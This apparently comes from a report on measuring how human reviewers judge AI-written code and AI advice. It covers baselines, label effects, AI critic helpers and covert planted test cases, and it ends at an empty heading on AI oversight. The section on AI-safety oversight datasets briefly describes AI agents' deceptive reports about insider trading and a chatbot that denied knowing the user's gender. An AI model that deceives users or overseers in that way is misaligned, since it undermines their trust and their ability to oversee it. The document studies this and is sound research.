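A March 2026 study measured how often experienced reviewers reject work that their own project once accepted. The participants were four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that the projects had previously merged. The researchers told them that some patches were written by people but not which ones. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving as their main reason that it didn't work, broke other code or was of poor quality.

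They accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%.

The researchers used the 68% as a baseline for the AI patches. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The adjusted scores averaged about 24 points lower than the models' scores on automated tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

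Dividing by the baseline makes sense if maintainers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none that don't. If they also accepted 10% of undeserving patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of patches deserved merging, rather than 50%, since (34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10) = 0.41. The researchers' margins of error also leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With a baseline of 81%, dividing would give 42%, and with a baseline of 55%, it would give 62%.

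The other 32% of human patches should not be counted as false rejections. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, so they had good reason to be cautious. They were looking at old versions of the code, and a project's conventions change. Maintainers also differ in how much polish they expect. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably requests for finishing touches. A patch's having been merged before also doesn't prove that it was sound.

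The figure also can't show bias against AI, because the maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. Some may have guessed from the style, but nobody compared their verdicts on the same patch labeled as AI-written and as human-written. Likewise, if the shop's programmers reject 32% of sound AI changes, the shop can't attribute that to the AI label until it knows how many of their colleagues' sound changes they would reject.

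### Counting the chances to make each error

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from an earlier experiment in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In this advice task, participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

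The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that the cadets were better only at resisting wrong advice. But the percentages depend on which rounds the totals include. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the public and 524 for the cadets. The totals in the table are close to these numbers, so they seem to include all such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong.

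Only about half the rounds had wrong advice, so the rate of following wrong advice in those rounds should be roughly twice the rate across all rounds, at 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. The paper's own regression, which uses only the rounds with wrong advice, gives 18.2% and 8.3%.

Doubling the other row gives rates of about 90% for both groups, which is hard to believe. The counts probably include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time. At that rate, they would have started out wrong in only about 59 of their 258 or so rounds with correct advice, too few to produce 229 genuine rejections.

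Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance avoid this problem by leaving out rounds where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In the rounds that remain, a skilled group, which makes few mistakes at first, gets few chances to reject correct advice and many to follow wrong advice. The practice scores, 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public, allow a rough estimate of the error rate per chance:

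| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, then followed wrong advice | 143 of 414 (35%) | 20 of 199 (10%) |
| Wrong at first, then rejected correct advice | 304 of 382 (80%) | 30 of 59 (51%) |

By these estimates, rejecting correct advice is still the more common error, but the cadets make both errors less often. The estimates assume that people did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, and that exactly half the advice was correct. They could be quite inaccurate, especially for the cadets' 59 rounds. Counting first answers separately for correct and incorrect advice would give the actual error rates.

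People may also have kept a wrong answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the advice, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Both groups changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI, so there is little sign of a particular dislike of AI. The advice was right only half the time, which the instructions didn't reveal, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best to ignore it.

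The comparison can't show that West Point's teaching caused the difference, because the groups differed in more than military training. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and 57% of the public sample were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

### Overcorrection when the AI is right

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task much closer to ordinary review. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Each worker checked ten figures, but only the last seven, four flawed and three sound, counted towards the results. The researchers call a miss an "undercorrection" and a false rejection an "overcorrection".

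The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some workers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but made fewer false rejections, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Beck and colleagues present the requirement mainly as a danger, because the extra work discouraged people from correcting the AI. Given the higher accuracy, it also seems to have discouraged many needless corrections. Because three of the seven cases were sound, a two-point gain in accuracy means that the false-rejection rate fell by at least 7 × 2 ÷ 3, or nearly five points, and by more once the extra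 misses are counted. But the gain disappeared after adjusting for workers' characteristics, so the safest conclusion is that the requirement made workers less inclined to reject figures and did little for accuracy.

If the shop's programmers have to repair whatever they reject at work but can reject with one click in the test, the test will probably overstate how often they make false rejections at work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them, so that rejecting takes no more effort than accepting.

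The first three figures had no lasting effect. Workers who saw three errors in a row made slightly more false rejections afterwards, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The bonus had no consistent effect either, perhaps because it was small and nine out of ten people couldn't win it.

Workers took an average of 55 seconds per figure whether they judged it correctly or not, so time spent was a poor guide to individual verdicts. Those who spent longer on the task as a whole missed fewer errors but made more false rejections. Reflexive rejection would produce the opposite pattern. The slower workers may have been unsure, or may have looked until they found something to object to.

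One of the test's three sound cases, a figure from a table in a BlackBerry report, shows why a majority vote can't replace expert re-adjudication. To see that the figure was correct, workers had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Experts had established the answer in two steps, but 79% of workers rejected it, most likely because they lacked this knowledge. Because the average false-rejection rate covered only three cases, this one added about 26 percentage points to it.

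The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show how many of the misses were due to automation bias. It also can't show how many of the false rejections were due to the AI label, because no workers saw the same figures attributed to a person.

### Why sceptics came out ahead

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Compared with the more favourable half, the more sceptical half rejected more figures, made more false rejections, missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably, which might seem a reason to hire sceptical reviewers.

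But four of the seven scored figures were flawed, and a test like that rewards anyone who leans towards rejection. If *f* is the flaw share, H the catch rate and F the false-rejection rate, then:

accuracy = *f* × H + (1 − *f*) × (1 − F)

A sceptic is therefore more accurate than an enthusiast only if the sceptic's lead in catch rate, divided by the excess in false rejection rate, is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*, where *f* is the share of cases that are flawed. If four out of seven cases are flawed, this threshold is 0.75, so a sceptic who catches eight more flaws per hundred flawed cases can wrongly reject ten more per hundred sound cases and still be more accurate. If 10% of cases are flawed, the threshold is 9, and the same sceptic is more accurate only with fewer than one extra false rejection per hundred sound cases.

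Two hypothetical reviewers, a sceptic and an enthusiast, are equally good at telling flawed cases from sound ones (d′ = 0.8). The sceptic rejects 73% of flawed cases and 42% of sound ones, while the enthusiast rejects 58% and 27%.

| Flaw share | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7 | 66% | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 71% |

The sceptic does better than the other reviewer on a test like Beck and colleagues' but much worse in a job where flaws are rare, even though the two are equally good at telling good work from bad. In practice, both would probably adjust how readily they reject work as flaws became rarer, but there is no reason to expect the sceptic's advantage to last. The sceptics in the study may also have been more skilled, and comparing d′ between the groups would show whether they were. But the study didn't assign attitudes at random,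 so even a clear difference in skill wouldn't prove that scepticism caused it.

Where a miss is very costly, sceptics may still have the lower expected cost.

### The same work with an AI label

People often give identical work a lower rating when they believe that an AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several experiments that show this. In 13 of them, with a total of more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another, 565 people liked the same paintings less, and rated them lower for beauty, novelty and meaning, when they were labelled "AI-generated". Readers also preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written.

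Only experiments that keep the work the same and change only the label can isolate the label's effect. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for an "AI penalty" compares different works by people and AI, so a lower rating may reflect lower quality. Blind review can't measure the label's effect either, because reviewers don't see a label. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), experts accepted or rejected scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the original draft, and the source made no difference to their decisions. This suggests the AI drafts were good enough once authors had edited them.

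In the largest recent experiment on code, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. A line in the description stated whether the author had used AI to help. This disclosure had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but the engineers rated the same code lower when the author was presented as a junior engineer instead of a senior one. If the shop replaces an AI's name with a colleague's, it should choose the colleague carefully, because a senior name could create a gap in ratings unrelated to AI.

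Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI accounted for all of the difference in ratings. Familiarity with AI may explain why the two studies differ, but the researchers didn't check whether all the Microsoft engineers had noticed the line about AI, so some may have missed it. The line also described a person who had used AI as a tool, and people might react differently to code that an AI had written alone.

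### From ratings to verdicts

A lower rating changes a verdict only if it pushes the work below the reviewer's threshold for acceptance. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers rather than people, therefore checked small rating penalties against a conference cut-off that admits only the top 27.4% of papers.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how a penalty could affect code review. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and reviewers accept any change above a fixed threshold. Gai and colleagues found a penalty of about 0.31 standard deviations. If reviewers accept 80% of changes without an AI label, a penalty of that size would reduce acceptance to 70% for changes with one. If they accept 98% without a label, the same penalty would reduce acceptance only to 96%. The Microsoft result is compatible with a penalty of up to 0.13 standard deviations on ratings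 of the author's competence, which would reduce acceptance from 80% to 76%. So even a study that finds no effect on ratings may be compatible with a few extra rejections in every hundred changes.

This calculation assumes that a lower opinion of the author carries over fully into the verdict, and there are signs that it doesn't. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students each reviewed six patches that bore either a person's name or the name of a repair program. The students rated the patches with a person's name higher for readability and style, but they were no more likely to accept them. They spent more time looking at the tests when a patch had the program's name. A reviewer who thinks less of a source may check its work more carefully, which takes time but needn't lead to more rejections. But with only 60 verdicts, the study could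 have missed a sizeable difference in acceptance.

The brain-scanning experiment by Huang and colleagues recorded many more decisions. In it, 36 students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each of 60 code changes, shown with a picture that identified the supposed author as a man, a woman or a machine. They accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. The differences among the three were statistically significant but small, and came mostly from the higher acceptance of changes labelled as a woman's. The gap between machine and man was 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly five points, so it could easily be chance.

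Records from real projects don't settle whether reviewers over-reject AI-written changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some field studies find lower acceptance rates for AI-written changes than for human ones, while others find higher rates for certain AI tools. These rates are hard to compare because the changes differ. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also found that most AI-written changes in its GitHub sample received no review, so a change may be unmerged because nobody looked at it, not because a reviewer rejected it.

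An overall acceptance rate also mixes sound and flawed work. Suppose an AI label raises the shop's catch rate from 60% to 75% and its false-rejection rate from 10% to 12%. Acceptance falls mainly because the programmers catch more bugs. If instead the catch rate stays at 60% and the false-rejection rate rises to 25%, the label has caused over-rejection. To tell these cases apart, the shop needs to swap labels on changes already known to be sound or flawed, and record whether programmers accept or reject them.

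## Testing reviewers who use an AI to help them check

The online shop may give its programmers an AI helper that reads each AI-written change and lists any problems. The helper may find a refund bug that the programmer would have missed, but it will also make mistakes. A programmer who rightly suspects a problem in the refund code may dismiss the suspicion after reading the helper's confident explanation of why the code is fine. Another may reject a good change because the helper reported a bug that doesn't exist.

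### Crossing the output with the advice

To detect both problems, the test has to vary whether the change is flawed and whether the helper is right about it.

| | Helper is right | Helper is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed change** | Helper names the real bug. A programmer who accepts has ignored a valid warning. | Helper finds no problem. A programmer who accepts may have dropped a valid objection or stopped looking. |
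| **Sound change** | Helper finds no problem. A programmer who rejects has over-rejected despite correct advice. | Helper reports a bug that isn't there. A programmer who rejects may have adopted a false objection. |

Some programmers would have made the same mistakes without the helper, so the test needs an unaided baseline. Each of the four combinations needs its own, because bugs that the helper misses may also be harder for people to find.

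Suppose programmers catch 60% of flaws and reject 10% of sound changes without the helper. With it, they catch 90% of the flaws it flags and 40% of those it misses. They reject 35% of the sound changes it wrongly flags and 5% of those it doesn't. If the helper flags 80% of flaws and 30% of sound changes, the overall catch rate is 80% and the false-rejection rate is 14%. If it flags only 30% of flaws, the catch rate is 55%, which is worse than the 60% without the helper. The shop can redo this calculation when the helper improves, provided programmers' trust in it doesn't change.

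A good helper is rarely wrong, which makes its errors hard to test. If it names 90% of flaws, a test with 50 flawed changes will include only about five that it missed. The shop can pick more changes with missed flaws from a large pool. It can also write wrong advice, then show the same change with right advice to some programmers and wrong advice to others. But programmers who see a lot of bad advice during the test may stop trusting the helper, and their results will then make it look less dangerous than it is at work.

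An AI helper can also criticise a flawed change for the wrong reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which tested AI models and not people, describes a sample of 100 AI reviews of flawed claims. All 100 contained some criticism, but a human annotator found that only 44 identified the actual flaw. The shop should record such advice as wrong and report the rate of catches made for the right reason alongside the ordinary catch rate.

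### AI critics and false objections

OpenAI built an early helper of this kind, CriticGPT, by training a version of GPT-4 to write comments on ChatGPT's code. McAleese and colleagues compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. Critic models still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where a separate bug detector was most confidently wrong. For naturally occurring bugs, raters who didn't know the source preferred CriticGPT's comments to a person's in 63% of comparisons.

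CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted some of them and seldom added any. Their finished reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by contractors working alone.

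CriticGPT criticized ChatGPT answers that had been rated "flawless", and contractors who saw the critiques agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. The figure was 6% when a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without a critique. CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers, which probably explains part of the gap. Persuasion could also explain some of it, but nobody can say how much without reference answers. In a separate experiment with reference answers, critiques made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running the code.

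Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs containing inserted faults, some with a draft review by ChatGPT. The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in the drafts. With a draft, they reported 11.8 issues per program, compared with 7.7 without one, but the extra issues were mostly minor. They found a median of half the inserted faults both with and without a draft. The drafts already identified 42% of these faults on average, so the developers found few more themselves, and they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on.

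The models in both experiments are now old, so their catch rates are a poor guide to current helpers. Neither experiment recorded whether people accepted or rejected sound code, so neither provides a false-rejection rate.

Later tests of the helpers themselves show that reviewers can still expect many false objections. *SWR-Bench* (2025) counted 1,101 false complaints from one code-review tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers examined 100 of them and found that 13 arose because the model didn't know the project's conventions or subject. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics that searched labelled datasets for errors wrongly flagged about 5–15% of the items.

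Asking several helpers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security hole. A practical test showed that the hole did not exist. The shop could likewise ask its programmers for an input that makes the code fail before they reject a change on the helper's word.

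### A large study of people's verdicts

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how help affected people's answers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The workers judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Other items tested reasoning or knowledge of facts and cultures.

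The researchers chose the datasets from more than forty candidates. Each had to be relevant to overseeing AI, realistic and available for use, with reference answers that were at least 90% accurate. A screening model also had to score below 70%, because people can't correct a model that makes almost no mistakes.

Three people judged each item unaided, and three more judged it with each of two forms of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence in each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Shi and colleagues compared the three people's most common answer with the answer that the model that had helped them gave on its own.

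They call the share of items where people are right and the model is wrong the opportunity, and the share where people are wrong and the model is right the risk. It follows that:

people's accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity − risk

Some of the figures below, including opportunity and risk with help, follow from the rates that Shi and colleagues published.

| | Unaided, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's candidate answers | Unaided, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's subtasks |
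|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |

Candidate answers barely changed overall accuracy because two effects nearly cancelled out. People with this help corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors, which lowered the opportunity by 5.6 percentage points, but they also made fewer mistakes where Sonnet was right, which lowered the risk by 4.8 points. With subtasks, the risk fell by more than the opportunity, so overall accuracy rose by two points even though people corrected fewer of Gemini's errors.

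The loss of opportunity matters to an organisation that wants people to catch what the model misses. Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would be right on 78.0% of items with unaided people and Sonnet (65.3% + 12.7%), but on only about 72% with people who had seen candidate answers. In practice, nobody knows this reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing between the two answers, mostly based on confidence. Even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below always using the more accurate source.

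### Which way the helper leans

The household plans come closest to ordinary review, because refusing an unsafe plan counts as a catch and refusing a safe one counts as a false rejection. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% unaided to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, so misses rose from about 10% to 19% and 15%. Accuracy rose on safe plans, so the help reduced false rejections. Overall accuracy on household plans in the main test set hides most of these changes, because it fell only from 84.7% to 82.6% with candidate answers and 84.1% with subtasks.

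Sonnet accepted plans more readily than people did. Among the plans that spelled out objects and actions, unaided people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People who saw Sonnet's candidate answers also accepted plans more readily than unaided people did.

Sonnet erred in the other direction on reports by AI agents that had traded shares after receiving inside information. It called 31 honest reports deceptive that unaided people had judged correctly, and people made the opposite mistake on only two. In one report, an agent told its manager that it had considered an insider's tip but had not acted on it directly. All three unaided people correctly judged the message honest. The three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers all called it deceptive, even though "honest" was one of the options, but they were less confident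 than the unaided group.

The reverse happened with a chatbot that assumed the user was male in an answer about eating disorders, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided people called this deceptive, but two of the three who saw candidate answers did not. The researchers chose these examples for their striking effects, so the examples show how help can mislead people, not how often it does. Still, offering alternatives did little to protect people in the deception dataset. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on its list was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one.

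Whether a helper raises false rejections therefore seems to depend on whether it tends to accept or reject outputs itself. The dentists who reported more decay in healthy teeth when an AI prompted them also fit this pattern. The evidence is still thin, because few studies separate people's verdicts on sound outputs by whether the advice they received was right or wrong.

### Limits of the study

Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies, and there is no record that they assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or care. This is a particular concern for the household plans, where all the unaided verdicts came from just 11 people, compared with 21 for candidate answers and 43 for subtasks.

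The comparison also uses the answer the model gave when working alone, which wasn't always the advice people saw. In two datasets that make up 39% of the items, the models working alone could search the web but the helpers could not. In one of these, a set of factual questions, candidate answers reduced people's accuracy by 26.3 points. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but people never saw it, and Gemini's subtasks led three people to three different wrong names. A tester should save the exact advice each reviewer saw and judge whether that advice was right.

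Finally, choosing items that are hard for models affects the averages. If the accuracy changes in the table stayed the same, candidate answers would raise people's overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 69% of the time, and subtasks would do so above about 56%. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the gain would be about six points with candidate answers and about ten with subtasks. But among 1,000 items, people would correct only about ten of the model's 50 errors with candidate answers, compared with 18 unaided, and an organisation that measured only overall accuracy would miss this drop.

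Shi and colleagues also found two mistakes in their own data that other testers could easily make. In one dataset, the unaided group at first had about seven answers per question, while the groups with help had about three. The most common answer in a larger group is more often right, so help looked harmful when it wasn't. In another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none from the subtask screen, which made subtasks look better than they were. The shop should use the same number of reviewers and the same answer form with and without the helper.

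### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Other types of AI help may do less damage. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested nine types on people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI helper had low confidence and gave the right verdict only about 60% of the time.

Seeing the helper's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 86% where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% where the helper's hidden verdict was right. Where it was wrong, people scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues didn't split these results by whether the sentence was accurate, so they can't show whether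 evidence reduced misses, false rejections or both.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found no harm from showing people an AI's two most likely answers. On items where the AI was unsure, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when its suggestions were correct and by a non-significant 5.3 points when they weren't. But unaided people got only 28.4% of these items right, so there were few correct answers that wrong suggestions could have led them to change.

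A verdict may also do less harm if people can check it quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check debt-collection filings against legal requirements. Their helper gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the relevant passages in the documents. Students with the helper were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The students were reviewing court filings, not AI outputs, but the shop's helper could similarly link each complaint to a line of code and a failing test.

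The benefit can disappear as reviewers improve. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, who had by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing only the evidence no longer helped on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low, and showing the helper's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were unaided. A helper that makes the shop's new programmers more accurate could therefore make its experienced ones less accurate, so the shop should test both groups.

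## Placing test cases in live work

Programmers who know that a batch of code changes is a test will probably read it more carefully than the changes they review in their usual work. An announced test therefore shows how well reviewers can do when they try, which may be better than how they usually do.

Laboratories can perform differently when they know a sample is a test. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe a 1977 study in which laboratories received some samples openly marked as tests and others disguised as routine work. Both false positives and false negatives were more common on the disguised samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) explains that an announced test can inflate a laboratory's results because staff may analyse the test sample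 several times and report the average, although they analyse ordinary samples once. Anecdotally, some laboratories have stopped all other work to concentrate on the test. Knowing about a test can also make people less careful, as Evans and colleagues suspected of their radiologists.

### How a planted case works

The alternative is to plant cases with known answers in real work without telling reviewers which ones they are. At the online shop, the process could run as follows:

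1. An engineer from another team adds a refund bug to a sound change, and a second engineer confirms that the result breaches the shop's written standard.
2. The review system puts the change in a programmer's queue at a random time, with the same kind of description and tests as any other change.
3. The system records the verdict and the programmer's reason for it.
4. An automatic block keeps the change out of the shop's software, whatever the verdict.
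5. The programmer learns that the change was planted, as does anyone else who might act on it.
6. The shop scores the verdict against the reference answer.

The block needs to be automatic because a person who has to remember every planted bug will eventually forget one. The Houston Forensic Science Center, whose programme Hundl and colleagues describe, takes similar care with the cases it has planted since 2015 among the blood samples, drugs, guns and fingerprints that the police send it. The planted fingerprints belong to staff volunteers, whom the centre has registered under false names in a local database. It uses these prints only in the kinds of case for which examiners don't search state or federal records. Some planted requests carry the names of real police officers, with their permission. The centre tells each officer about the request, because an officer who denied knowing about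 the case would reveal the test.

### Threat image projection

Airports have the most mature version of this method. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer inspects the scan again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

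Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. To check the validity of officers' detection scores, they compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who spotted more projected items also did better in the covert tests, and an officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

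However, officers found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than in the projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who catches 90% of projections should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. This may be partly because some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Projection scores are therefore better for comparing officers, or for following a team over time, than for estimating how many real bombs would get through.

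Comparing individuals takes a lot of planted cases. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. The usual minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups, while decisions with consequences for individuals call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its reliability becomes:

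*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

In the first six months, 93 projected images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, reaching 0.9 takes 3.86 times as many, or about 360. In the last six months, the airport would have needed 189 images per officer for 0.7 and 728 for 0.9, and no officer had seen that many. The average catch rate had risen over the four years, so most scores were bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

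Code reviewers see far fewer cases. If a programmer at the shop reviews 20 changes a week and 4% of them contain a planted flaw, reaching 100 planted flaws takes almost two and a half years. A team of 25 programmers would reach 100 in five weeks. The shop can therefore measure its team this way, but it would struggle to rank individual programmers.

The airport data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags officers rejected, but many of those rejections were correct, for example because a bag contained too much liquid. Some systems insert complete images of bags instead of adding an item to a real one. These images can include harmless bags, which makes it possible to measure false alarms.

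Airports also hope that projections will keep officers alert by showing them threats more often and giving them feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports a benefit from similar cases in laboratory searches for rare targets. One of its experiments tests whether the feedback is essential or whether the added cases simply make targets seem more common. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Buser and colleagues note that feedback can also mislead, because an officer who learns that a suspicious item was not a projection may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a programmer who objects to a real change and sees the message "not a test" could drop a valid objection.

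### How planting changes what it measures

Planted flaws make flaws more common. Suppose that the AI tool produces 1,000 changes, of which 10 are flawed:

| Planted cases added | Flawed cases | Flaw share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 40 flawed | 50 of 1,040 | 4.8% |
| 40 flawed, 40 sound | 50 of 1,080 | 4.6% |
| 5 flawed, 5 sound | 15 of 1,010 | 1.5% |

With 40 planted flaws, the programmers see flaws nearly five times as often as before, and four out of five flaws they find are planted. They will probably become more willing to reject changes, as people did when the scored feedback cases on a labelling platform contained more targets. The measured catch rate will then be right if the shop keeps planting flaws, but too high if it stops. Bringing the share of flaws back to 1% would take 3,960 additional sound cases. It is easier to spread the planted flaws over more changes,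 since 40 among 8,000 would raise the share only from 1% to 1.5%.

The shop still needs to plant some sound changes, as in any other test, so that spotting a planted change doesn't reveal the answer. If every planted change is flawed, programmers may learn to reject anything that looks planted. The Houston centre plants samples both with and without alcohol in its blood-alcohol work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 228 samples with alcohol and 89 without. The simplest sound case for the shop is a real change that experts have already examined, because it can go live if the programmer accepts it.

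Planted flaws that programmers recognise as tests inflate the measured catch rate. If programmers recognise a share *q* of the planted flaws and reject all of those, but catch the rest at their ordinary rate H, the measured rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)H. A team that normally catches 60% of flaws but recognises 30% of the planted ones will score 72%.

Analysts at the Houston centre had completed 901 planted cases by the end of 2018 and had identified 51 of them (5.7%) as tests. In drug analysis, they identified 31 of 284 (11%). The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The centre gives analysts a gift card for spotting a planted case and charges them $1 for a wrong guess, then uses their reasons to make later cases more realistic. This probably encourages analysts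 to report clues they would otherwise keep to themselves, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

The centre rated all 901 results satisfactory, which is reassuring about gross errors but can't be used to distinguish better analysts from weaker ones. The rating also didn't cover everything. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and the centre responded by adding another check.

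Covert tests at American airports had a more serious problem with recognition. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), officers did worse when a contractor for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) repeated covert tests at 40 airports than when local staff had run them. TSA officials suspected that officers had known about some of the earlier tests, and seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom officers wouldn't recognise.

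### Two proposals for AI oversight

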